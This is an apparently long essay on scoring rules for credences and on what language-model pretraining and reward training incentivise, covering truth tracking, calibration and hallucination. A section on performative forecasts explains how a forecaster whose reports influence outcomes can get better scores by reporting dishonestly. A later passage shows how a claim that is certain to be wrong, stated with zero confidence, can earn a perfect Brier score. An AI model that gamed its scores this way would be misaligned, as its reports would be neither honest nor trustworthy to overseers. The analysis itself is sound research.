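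Joyce replies by appealing to what he calls modesty. Credences are modest if the person who holds them expects some other credences to be more accurate. Such a person seems to be undermining herself, much like someone who says "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Giving each side of a fair die a credence of 1/6 is clearly reasonable, but those credences are modest under most rules of the liberal and conservative type, so Joyce rejects the rules. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that he is now rewarding self-trust or coherence as well as accuracy, which a veritist can't do unless those things lead to accuracy. They make a similar complaint about the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who derives strict propriety partly from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to being calibrated.

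Daoust and Côté-Bouchard are right that "closer is better" does not single out the strictly proper rules. But their liberal stockbroker is hard to make sense of. To work out that 0.84 is best, she has to weigh the two outcomes at 0.7 and 0.3. If she goes on betting and planning at 0.7, then 0.7 is her credence, and 0.84 is just a number she writes down. If she moves to 0.84 and relies on it, the same calculation now makes 0.97 best, and after that 0.999, although she has learned nothing. Under the conservative rule, her credence would drift toward 0.5 in the same way. This defence of strict propriety rests on the role credences play in betting and planning, so it doesn't obviously add a second value to accuracy, though Daoust and Côté-Bouchard might say that stable opinions are a value too.

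Doctors can also be cautious without distorting their credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way of scoring outright belief in which a true belief scores R and a false one scores −W. If someone has a credence of p in a statement, believing it has an expected score of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W). If R is 2 and W is 3, the threshold is 0.6, so someone with a credence of 0.65 should believe the statement. If R is 1 and W is 2, the threshold rises to about 0.67, so she should suspend judgement. Two doctors can therefore agree that a diagnosis is 65% likely and still differ over whether to accept it.

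### Accuracy as average practical success

Levinstein has a different explanation of what is special about strictly proper rules. He starts with a person who wants only practical success and asks how she would value her credences before knowing what she will need them for.

In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She does better to take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. This decision depends only on which side of 2/5 her credence falls, so a credence of 0.5 is as good here as one of 0.9.

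But Alice may also have to decide whether to cancel a picnic or buy tickets for a baseball game, and each of those decisions has its own threshold. Let q stand for a threshold, and let m(q) be the weight she gives to decisions with that threshold, which is the probability density of facing one multiplied by the stakes she expects. If it rains, a credence of x misleads her in the decisions whose threshold is above x, because she fails to prepare for rain. If it stays dry, it misleads her in those whose threshold is below x. Her expected losses are then

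- if it rains: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq
- if it stays dry: ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that any pair of losses built this way is a proper scoring rule, and is strictly proper if m(q) is positive almost everywhere. Setting m(q) = 2 for every threshold gives (1 − x)² and x², the Brier score. Setting m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is log loss.

The Brier score can be understood as an expected loss of money. Suppose a ticket pays $2 if it rains, and a machine sets its price at random between $0 and $2. With a credence of 0.7 in rain, Alice will buy the ticket at any price up to $1.40. If it rains, there is a 30% chance that she turned the ticket down, missing an average profit of 30 cents, so her expected loss is 9 cents. If it stays dry, there is a 70% chance that she bought a worthless ticket, at an average price of 70 cents, so her expected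 loss is 49 cents. In dollars, these losses equal her Brier scores, which are 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

Log loss suits someone whose most important decisions have probability thresholds near 0 or 1. For Levinstein, the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 probability that his house will burn down next year matters a great deal, because it affects how much insurance he should buy. Log loss still doesn't fit him perfectly, since he would treat one chance in a million and one in ten million alike. On his account, no single scoring rule is correct for everyone, and a person's rule also determines which evidence is most worth gathering.

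Levinstein agrees with the veritists that accuracy is the only epistemic good, but disagrees about why it is good. He describes its value as almost separable from practical value, because Alice can assess her credences without having a specific decision in mind. The investor would value her credences in the same way. She wants them to be accurate because she doesn't yet know which shares she will be offered, and this general preference for accuracy could look a lot like the scientist's.

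The investor's measure differs from the scientist's where she expects to make no decisions. For example, one report couldn't change her mind about buying the shares. Her weight m is zero over the whole range of confidence the report could lead to, so by her measure it makes no difference. This makes her measure proper but not strictly proper. The scientist's measure has some weight everywhere, whether or not anything will ever depend on the answer.

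Daoust and Côté-Bouchard press this point against Levinstein with an example. Someone with ten seconds to live and no interest in trees could find out whether the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods is even. She knows that no decision will ever depend on the answer. Levinstein's argument then gives her no reason to measure her accuracy about the sequoias with a strictly proper rule, or to care about it at all. He can reply that people are rarely certain that a fact will never be useful, and that a remote possibility is enough for the theorem. That reply is reasonable for most facts and most people, but it also means that concern for accuracy and concern for success can coincide on almost every question, and that only questions with no practical use reliably distinguish them.

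Another difficulty is that some beliefs are useful because they are false. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard describe a very sick woman who would be greatly comforted by believing that she will survive. Levinstein sets such cases aside by assuming that people place no direct value on holding a belief. He also assumes that a person's credence in an event has no effect on whether it happens. Without that second assumption, even someone who values only accuracy can have a reason to believe something false.

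### Credences that change the facts

Konek and Levinstein discuss a case that the philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily is walking in a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out to play. Emily has to settle on a credence that the child in front of her is there and, for each of the other ten, a credence that the child will come out.

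If she believes her eyes, x is 1. She is perfectly accurate about the child in front of her, but each of the other ten has a 50% chance of coming out, so she can do no better than a credence of 0.5 that each will come out. Her total Brier loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, she has a loss of 1 for that belief, but all ten children are sure to come out, and she can be certain that they will. Her total loss is then 1, so she is more accurate overall if she denies what she can plainly see.

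Log loss rules out this exact trade because a credence of 0 in a truth has an infinite penalty. But if Emily lowers her credence that the visible child is there only to 0.1, each of the other children has a 0.95 chance of coming out, and her total expected log loss still falls from 6.9 to 4.3. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone could construct a case in which such a trade improves expected accuracy.

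Most people will think Emily would be irrational to take it. This is awkward for a veritist, because Emily would be giving up accuracy in one place to get more elsewhere, and it is normally rational to make such trades in pursuit of a goal.

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* gives a simpler case, without the bribe. A yoga student's perfectly reliable teacher tells her that only self-doubt can stop her doing a handstand, and that her chance of success will equal her credence that she will succeed. The student is 50% confident, and the news gives her no reason to become more or less so. But if she became certain of either success or failure, she would be right, and her credence would be perfectly accurate. If she stays at 0.5, her Brier loss will be 0.25 whether or not she succeeds.

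Carr argues that 0.5 is still reasonable because the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure. It would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty that the student will succeed and certainty that she will fail, but nothing in between. The student may also have good evidence, from watching herself or from a brain scan, that she tends to stay uncertain in situations like this.

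In a variant of the case, the student will succeed if and only if her credence in success is no higher than 0.5. She is then most accurate with a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, which gives a total Brier loss of 0.25. The best coherent option, 0.5 in each, has a loss of 0.50. Aiming at accuracy, which Joyce used to justify coherence, therefore favours incoherence here, and the philosopher Michael Caie has argued that people should sometimes be incoherent in such cases.

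### Carr's dilemma

Joyce's theorem is not wrong, so something in the comparison must have changed. Carr locates it in the way epistemic utility theorists calculate. When they compare two sets of credences, they compare them in every possible world, including worlds in which the person holds neither. Ordinary decision theory compares the results of adopting each option. If credences don't affect the facts, the two methods agree. In the handstand case they don't. Here are the expected Brier losses for a student whose current credence is 0.5:

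| Credence she might adopt | Counting its effect on the handstand | Ignoring its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Carr thinks this leaves epistemic utility theorists with a dilemma. If they count the effects of adopting a credence, as ordinary decision theory does, they can make good sense of the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. But they then have to give up coherence and the usual rules for responding to evidence whenever breaking them would make beliefs more accurate. If they ignore the effects, they keep these norms but lose the explanation of why anyone should follow them. The student knows that a credence of 1 would be perfectly accurate if she had it, so the 0.50 in the last column can't be the accuracy she expects from adopting it.

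Carr prefers to ignore the effects. She concludes that rationality does not require people to aim at true belief, and that the norms need a different justification, which nobody has yet given. Carr (2019) later suggests that a theory of this kind could allow rational people to be modest, which would weaken Joyce's reason for insisting on strict propriety. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also think that philosophers have conflated two projects, and that propriety can't be a norm of epistemic decision theory as they understand it.

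### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein believe they can keep both the norms and the aim. They rely on a distinction philosophers call direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with a shopping trip. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the list says butter and the man has picked up margarine, he has made a mistake and should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written butter when he picked up margarine, the mistake is hers and she should change her notes.

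Desires are like the shopping list, in that actions are good when they make the world match them, whereas beliefs are like the detective's notes and are good when they match the world. If the detective slipped butter into the man's basket to match her notes, the notes would become accurate, but she would deserve no credit as an observer.

Konek and Levinstein therefore evaluate adopting a credence separately from having one. Adopting a credence is an act, which like any other act is good insofar as it causes what the person wants, while having a credence is a state, which is good insofar as it fits the facts, however they came about. If accuracy is all Emily wants, taking the bribe is the best thing she can do, but the resulting state would still be irrational because it includes a credence of 0 that there is a child in front of her. To compare states, she should use her present credences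 about the world and ignore any influence the states might have on it. The last column of the table uses this calculation, so it also leaves the yoga student at 0.5.

Joyce has made a similar reply, and Carr's objection to his version applies here too. The reply works well when the accurate option leads to a state that is bad in itself, like Emily's. But the yoga student who becomes certain of success ends up with a coherent, perfectly accurate credence, and the only fault is in how she reached it.

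Konek and Levinstein can accept that, because they don't claim that following their standard always leaves people closer to the truth. They claim only that fit is what makes a credence good, and that a person should judge the fit from what she now has reason to think. Carr would say that this no longer counts as aiming at accuracy. Yet all three would have Emily believe her eyes and would let the student remain unsure. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how to describe a norm they share, but it matters to a veritist, who hoped to derive that norm from the value of accuracy.

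The scientist seeks accurate credences for their own sake, but so would someone who took Emily's bribe or rigged an experiment to make its result easier to predict. We wouldn't normally say that either of those people cares about the truth. So treating accuracy as an end has to mean wanting one's credences to fit the facts, without arranging the facts or one's other beliefs to get a better score.

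### Forecasts that influence their subject

Public forecasts often affect the events they predict. If a respected analyst says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors studied scoring rules for such forecasts and found that the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes after making it.

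Suppose that when a forecaster reports a probability of q, the chance of the event becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. Reporting 0.5 makes the chance 0.5, and no other report matches the chance it produces. One might expect a strictly proper rule to favour it. The expected Brier losses are:

| Report | Resulting chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
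| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The self-consistent report, 0.5, has the highest expected loss. If c is the resulting chance, the expected loss is (q − c)² + c(1 − c), as before, but now the report also affects the second term. Reporting 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.04 to the first term, because the report is 0.2 away from the chance. But it takes 0.09 off the second term, because an event with a chance of 0.8 is easier to predict than one with a chance of 0.5. Substituting 0.2 + 0.6q for c gives an expected loss of 0.25 − 0.2(q − 0.5)², which is highest at q = 0.5 and falls toward both ends.

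Log loss deters a report of exactly 0 or 1 but doesn't solve the problem. The best reports under log loss are about 0.83 and about 0.17, which score equally well. A report of 0.83 makes the chance 0.70.

A weaker influence also distorts the report, though by less. If the chance is 0.2 + 0.2q, the self-consistent report is 0.25, with an expected Brier loss of 0.1875. Reporting 0.17 lowers the loss to about 0.183, although the chance is then 0.23. The forecaster still gains by reporting too low, because a lower report makes the event less likely and so more predictable.

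Strict propriety guarantees that honest reports get the best expected score only when reports don't affect the chances. In the first example, a forecaster who reports 1 knows that the chance is only 0.8. The report is both dishonest and inaccurate, yet it earns the better score. Someone who compared average Brier losses over many such events would prefer this forecaster to the honest one. A calibration check would reveal the problem, because only 80% of the events reported as certain would happen.

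The forecaster who reports a probability of 1 changes the world to match the report, instead of matching the report to the world as the honest forecaster does. An outcome-based score gives a forecaster a reason to do this whenever its reports influence outcomes enough and it can anticipate that influence. A low loss is therefore good evidence that the forecaster matched its reports to the world only where the forecasts could not have affected the outcomes, or where someone has checked that they didn't.

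### What the theory takes for granted

Epistemic utility theory supplies a standard for grading credences, but its arguments give a person a reason to meet that standard only if she already has credences and values their accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about an argument for norms on outright belief. That argument requires people to avoid being dominated under scoring systems they don't use, which raises the question of why anyone should care about doing badly by values that are not their own. The same question applies to someone who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and doesn't mind being inaccurate. Joyce's argument can show her that 0.5 and 0.5 would be closer to the truth, but it doesn't show that she should want her credences to be closer.

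Levinstein can offer her a practical reason, because incoherent credences lead to bad decisions. But he assumes that she already has coherent credences and preferences and chooses whatever has the best expected result. Neither argument explains how something could acquire credences or come to value their accuracy.

The standard is less demanding than the arguments built on it. Carr notes that the theory can be read as a way for observers to evaluate beliefs, without implying that people choose what to believe. On that reading, it applies to anything that produces numbers between 0 and 1. We can calculate a Brier score for a weather app, or for a forecaster who says 0.7 to everything, as easily as for the scientist. A language model's log loss is a score of this kind, and what it measures depends on what the model was predicting.

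## What next-word training rewards

Pretraining grades a model's predictions of text, and whether the text is true doesn't enter the calculation. Take a passage that begins "A goldfish's memory lasts about three". Many people believe the next word should be "seconds", although goldfish can remember things for months. Suppose that 80% of the writers who begin this way continue with "seconds" and the other 20% with "months". Log loss is strictly proper, so the lowest average loss goes to a model that gives "seconds" exactly 0.8:

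| Probability given to "seconds" | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 3.69 |

The last row describes a model that has learned the truth about goldfish and bases every prediction on it. This model has by far the worst score, even though its probabilities are the most accurate in the table if we read them as credences about goldfish. A model that has learned the truth could still get the best score, but only if it keeps what it has learned about goldfish separate from its predictions of what people will write.

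### How context changes the best prediction

The figure of 0.8 is an average over all writers, and most passages contain clues about who is writing. Suppose a fifth of the passages come from careful authors, who write "seconds" only 20% of the time, while everyone else writes it 95% of the time. The overall share is still 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.80. But a model that can tell the two groups apart will give "seconds" a probability of 0.2 for careful authors and 0.95 for everyone else, which lowers its average loss from 0.50 to 0.26.

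Most clues are less decisive. Suppose 60% of the careful authors, and 5% of the others, have already mentioned the goldfish's Latin name. The probability that a passage with the Latin name comes from a careful author is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75, and the best prediction for "seconds" is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.39.

Clues can also make the falsehood more probable. After three pages of astrology, the best prediction for a claim about the planets is whatever an astrologer would write. Recognizing the careful authors doesn't help if they share a mistake. A model pretrained only on second-century astronomy would get its lowest loss by predicting text in which the sun goes around the earth, however well it could pick out the best astronomers.

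### Consistent and scattered errors

Truth might still have an advantage, because a question often has only one right answer but many wrong ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one set of problems, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, so the false answers were as systematic as the true ones.

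A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability when there were equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The correct solution got 47% to 49% against the false rule when the competing solutions were equally long, so the models showed no preference for it. It got 59% against random errors, but only in the largest of the four main models, which had 86 million weights. The models followed the majority when systematic errors outnumbered correct solutions, preferring the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false and in 90% when 80% were.

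The 59% is a much smaller advantage than the same 86-million-weight model showed on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer. On that test, it favoured the correct solution in 87% of pairs. But if a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each of ten errors, the correct answer wins every comparison, even though the ten errors together are just as probable. An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper relied on such comparisons, and he withdrew its central argument after adding up the probabilities of all the errors.

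In models with up to 3 billion weights, the correct solution got about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against the false rule. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation. The correct answer did somewhat better against that rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why.

A popular misconception is more like the false rule than a random error, because everyone who holds it makes the same mistake. But a misconception can also conflict with other things people write. For example, an article about training goldfish to press a lever makes little sense if goldfish forget everything within three seconds. Krestnikov's false rules had few such conflicts with the rest of the data, so his experiments may understate how much true claims support each other.

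### Tracking truth as a means of prediction

Some critics have concluded that a model trained this way cannot be sensitive to truth. Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences without reference to meaning, and Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means of achieving it. Their example is an investor who cares only about her returns but needs beliefs about companies to earn them. Similarly, distinguishing truth from falsehood may help a model predict the next word.

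This shows only that a model could come to track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann describe two kinds of situation in which the pressure to do so is weak or absent. In the first, having beliefs is useful but having true ones isn't. In some evolutionary models, for example, an organism does better if it misperceives what it stands to gain from dealing with others. In the second, forming beliefs isn't useful at all. An animal whose surroundings never change may do better with a fixed response than by learning, which takes time and can go wrong.

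Tracking the truth helps a model predict only some text. The truth about goldfish memory has little effect on what most people write about it, so a model that knows the myth would predict that text little better by also knowing the truth. A model can also predict "time" after "Once upon a" without representing anything about the world. How much pretraining leads a model to track the truth, and whether the resulting states are beliefs, are therefore largely empirical questions, as Levinstein and Herrmann conclude.

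Some defenders of language models make the stronger claim that to predict people's writing about the world well, a model must represent what is true, what the writer believes and where the two differ, just as it must represent whether the text is in English or French. They argue that people who write about the world are mostly trying to keep track of it, because false beliefs eventually cause them problems, but that they also write to persuade and sometimes deceive each other.

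This argument is most convincing when facts affect the text without passing through the writer's opinions. For example, a model trained on a doctor's casebook from 1650 needs his theory of the bodily humours to predict his explanations. But it needs something closer to the truth about disease to predict which patients die, because he recorded deaths that his theory gave him no reason to expect. A lot of writing, however, repeats what other people have written, and facts influence it only weakly. A model can predict the goldfish sentence just by knowing what writers believe.

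Even where the argument works, the model is like the investor rather than the scientist, because pretraining rewards tracking the truth only to the extent that this lowers the loss.

### How a model could learn to separate true from false

Even a model that has memorised the usual answer to every question can predict the next word better by tracking truth, because a writer who has said one false thing is more likely to say another. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax may well go on to write that the earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and shows how it could lead a network to represent whether a statement is true.

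Their evidence that falsehoods cluster comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of these events were false. If false events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. However, labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "the army did not attack" contains an event labelled false even if the sentence is true. The hypothesis needs false assertions to cluster, which is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

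The rest of the work uses artificial data, where the hypothesis holds by design. Each example consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ (rho), both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France, Lima, Japan, Oslo". The two kinds of example don't differ in style, so the only clue to whether the second attribute will be correct is whether the first one was.

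How much does a model gain by using this clue? Suppose it has memorised all the correct answers and the number of possible attributes, A, is large. If it ignores the clue, its best prediction gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the others. Its average loss is then

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A.

If it can tell which kind of example it is reading, it has no loss on the true ones and a loss of log A on the random ones, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A. The difference between the two losses is

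H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the entropy of ρ, a measure of how uncertain the model would otherwise be about which kind of example it has. With logarithms to base 2, the saving is in bits:

| Share of true examples (ρ) | Saving per prediction, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

This incentive to distinguish truth from falsehood disappears if every training example is true. That complicates the suggestion by Hofweber and colleagues that pretraining on text selected for its truth could give a model beliefs.

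#### The one-layer model

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied about the simplest network that can use the clue. It has one attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a normalisation step, which rescales each internal vector to a standard length. When the network predicts the second attribute, attention has already mixed in information from the first pair. The first subject adds a component for the attribute the network has memorised for it, and the first attribute subtracts a component for itself. These components largely cancel out after "France, Paris" but not after "France, Lima", where the combined vector is longer.

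Normalisation shrinks a longer vector more, including the part that encodes the answer for the second subject. The network therefore predicts "Tokyo" confidently after "France, Paris" and much less confidently after "France, Lima". The paper proves that, in this network, normalisation is also what lets a linear boundary, the kind a simple probe can find, separate true first pairs from false ones.

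A version that learned all its weights, with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, went through two phases. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of examples, and at this stage it predicted the memorised answer with near certainty even after a false first pair. Its internal states began to separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time it became less confident after false ones.

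The order makes sense, because the model can't detect that "Lima" is wrong until it has learned "Paris". The size of the rewards may also help to explain the delay. With 512 possible attributes, memorising the answers reduces the loss by almost 9 bits per prediction, while detecting falsehoods reduces it by another 0.08. The separation took longer to appear as ρ increased. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999, but in this version it never appeared when every example was true.

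#### Evidence from larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small conventional language models on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false, and the models went through the same two phases. The team then tested Llama 3 8B, which Meta had pretrained on ordinary text. When a factual sentence followed two false sentences, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the model's internal states in the direction that separates true statements from false ones tended to make the correct answer more probable again.

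This suggests that Llama represents something like truth and uses it, as tracking truth requires. But Llama uses it partly to determine when to give a wrong answer. A model trained to continue text should predict more errors after errors, so tracking truth better can make its output more likely to be false.

The two phases were much less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published snapshots throughout training. It correctly completed 0.6% of the test facts at step 1,000, 24% at step 3,000 and 88% at the end. The extra uncertainty it showed after false statements developed largely alongside this, measuring 0.005, 0.22 and 0.52 at the same three points. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one possible route among several.

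The toy model also defines truth in an unusual way, as the attribute that appears most often with a given subject. If a model had learned only this, "seconds" would count as the truth about goldfish memory, and a biology textbook that said "months" would look unreliable. The model would then assign a lower probability to the textbook's next claim being correct.

### What is true and what sounds true

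For most familiar facts, the most common answer is also the correct one, so only exceptions can show whether a model is tracking what is common or what is correct. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such exceptions in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using snapshots of two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Each prompt began with labelled examples that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It ended with a question about a common misconception or a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

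During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true, rather than steadily improving. In a related test, the example sums had the answers 1, 2 and 3, so a model that continued the pattern would say 4 instead of doing the next sum. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

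The pretraining loss appeared stable during these switches. If a model can switch between truth and plausibility with so little effect on its loss, log loss only weakly rewards truth over plausibility. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of processing text compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which one prevails. Larger models adopted the shallow patterns less often, but they still switched on harder tasks.

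A snapshot could represent truth and still score badly on this test, because the labelled examples fit both "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true". The model may have been able to follow either rule and followed the second.

### Calibration over meanings

A model can word the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and pretraining scores each token of each version separately. It is therefore surprising that base models are often well calibrated about the answer itself. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. They then checked whether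 that group's answer was correct.

Their explanation is that a badly calibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the two-answer questions where its confidence is 0.7. Lowering its confidence to 0.6 on those questions would cut its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

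To make such an adjustment, a model has to change the probabilities of its words, starting with the first. It therefore has to be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up saying Paris, but not whether Paris is correct. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone. Where the add-on learned this easily, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated.

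More than 650 evaluations tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. The smaller models answered fewer questions correctly, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

This calibration broke down when base models reasoned step by step about mathematics. A model that works through a problem often can't tell in advance what answer it will reach, so it can't make the easy adjustment. On school mathematics problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but many of their samples gave other answers, so the models were underconfident.

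Further training can also worsen calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version later trained on preferences between answers, a method that doesn't use a proper scoring rule. The chat format may contribute too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether such models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow the chat format.

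The theory concerns calibration to the text a model learned from, which is its most important limit for the question of truth. This makes little difference on trivia, because most people who write about the capital of France get it right. But if 80% of people who write about goldfish memory claim it lasts seconds, a model that answers "seconds" 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated to what people write, even though biologists would mark that answer wrong. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

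### Why a good predictor makes things up

Even a model trained on error-free text will write falsehoods. Suppose it has no information about a certain person's birthday. The best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1/365. But to write a sentence stating the birthday, the model has to pick one date, and it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Pretraining scores the probabilities the model assigns and doesn't check whether the sentences it generates are true.

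*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a lower bound on how often a calibrated model makes up arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it can't work out from anything else in its data. The bound is close to the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. That fraction indicates how much the data leaves out. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that writes about birthdays as often as people do will have to invent some.

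The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in the training text or to systematic ones such as sums, so it can't explain every false statement a model makes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to errors in general and to any kind of network, and predicts that realistic training text, which contains mistakes and half-truths, will produce even more errors.

### Truth-telling as one author among many

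If pretraining teaches a model to imitate many authors, developers might try to add an author who always tells the truth. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposes this in *Dream, Truth, & Good*. He thinks current training muddles imagining text, telling the truth and being good, and he would train them as separate layers.

During pretraining, the model would infer a vector for each author, a list of numbers that helps to predict what that author writes. It would infer similar vectors for dates and other facts about a document. Developers could then set these vectors directly instead of hoping that a clever prompt suggests the right kind of author. If some direction among the author vectors corresponded to being knowledgeable, they could move the author vector as far as possible in that direction.

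The truth layer would be one more author vector, fine-tuned to know as much as possible. Its training would include imitating each of the other authors on request, so that it could draw on everything the network had learned from them. The other authors would stay unchanged, so the model could still write convincing fiction or predict what an astrologer would say. Most users would talk to another author, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, which would consult the truth layer when working out what is good.

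This would mean the whole network doesn't have to prefer truth, since a model can represent both the goldfish myth and the facts about goldfish and attribute them to different authors. But a commenter on the post objects that imitating an author who knows everything would lead the model to make up more answers. Suppose a user asks, "How many fingers am I holding behind my back?" An all-knowing author would give a number rather than say "I don't know," so a good imitation will give one too, even though the model has no information about the right answer. If one to five fingers are equally likely, it will be wrong 80% of the time.

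The commenter's alternative is an author who knows exactly what the model knows. A mismatch in knowledge also affects ordinary fine-tuning, because people who write example answers often know things the model doesn't. A model that copies their confidence will guess whenever it doesn't know the answer.

Demski's proposal can accommodate the correction. He describes the truth-telling author as a real one, the AI system that developers are training, and that system has no information about how many fingers the user is holding up. The example answers should therefore include "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the information. To write them, developers would first have to check the model's answers against the facts to find out which questions the model can answer correctly. Predicting existing text doesn't include this check.

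## What training on scored answers and forecasts rewards

Later stages of training can score a model's claims against the facts instead of against what people write. If the correct answer to a question about goldfish memory is "months", then "seconds" earns nothing, however popular it is. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This favours true answers but doesn't reward expressing doubt. If the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, stating it flatly earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

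Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that doubt counts. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, and a confidence q from 0 to 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

which is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 if the model was 90% confident, but only 0.01 if it was 10% confident.

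### Why the likeliest answer pays best

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast, so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)
= p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is therefore highest when the model states the true chance, q = p, and it then equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

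It isn't obvious in advance that the reward will favour the likeliest answer, because a model that answers freely also chooses the claim it will be scored on. A weather forecaster has to say something about tomorrow's rain. A model can write an answer that is certain to be wrong, give it a confidence of 0, and get a perfect Brier score. The point for a right answer always outweighs this temptation when the other term is a Brier score. With log loss it doesn't. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative over much of the range:

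| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Right answer plus Brier score | Right answer plus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
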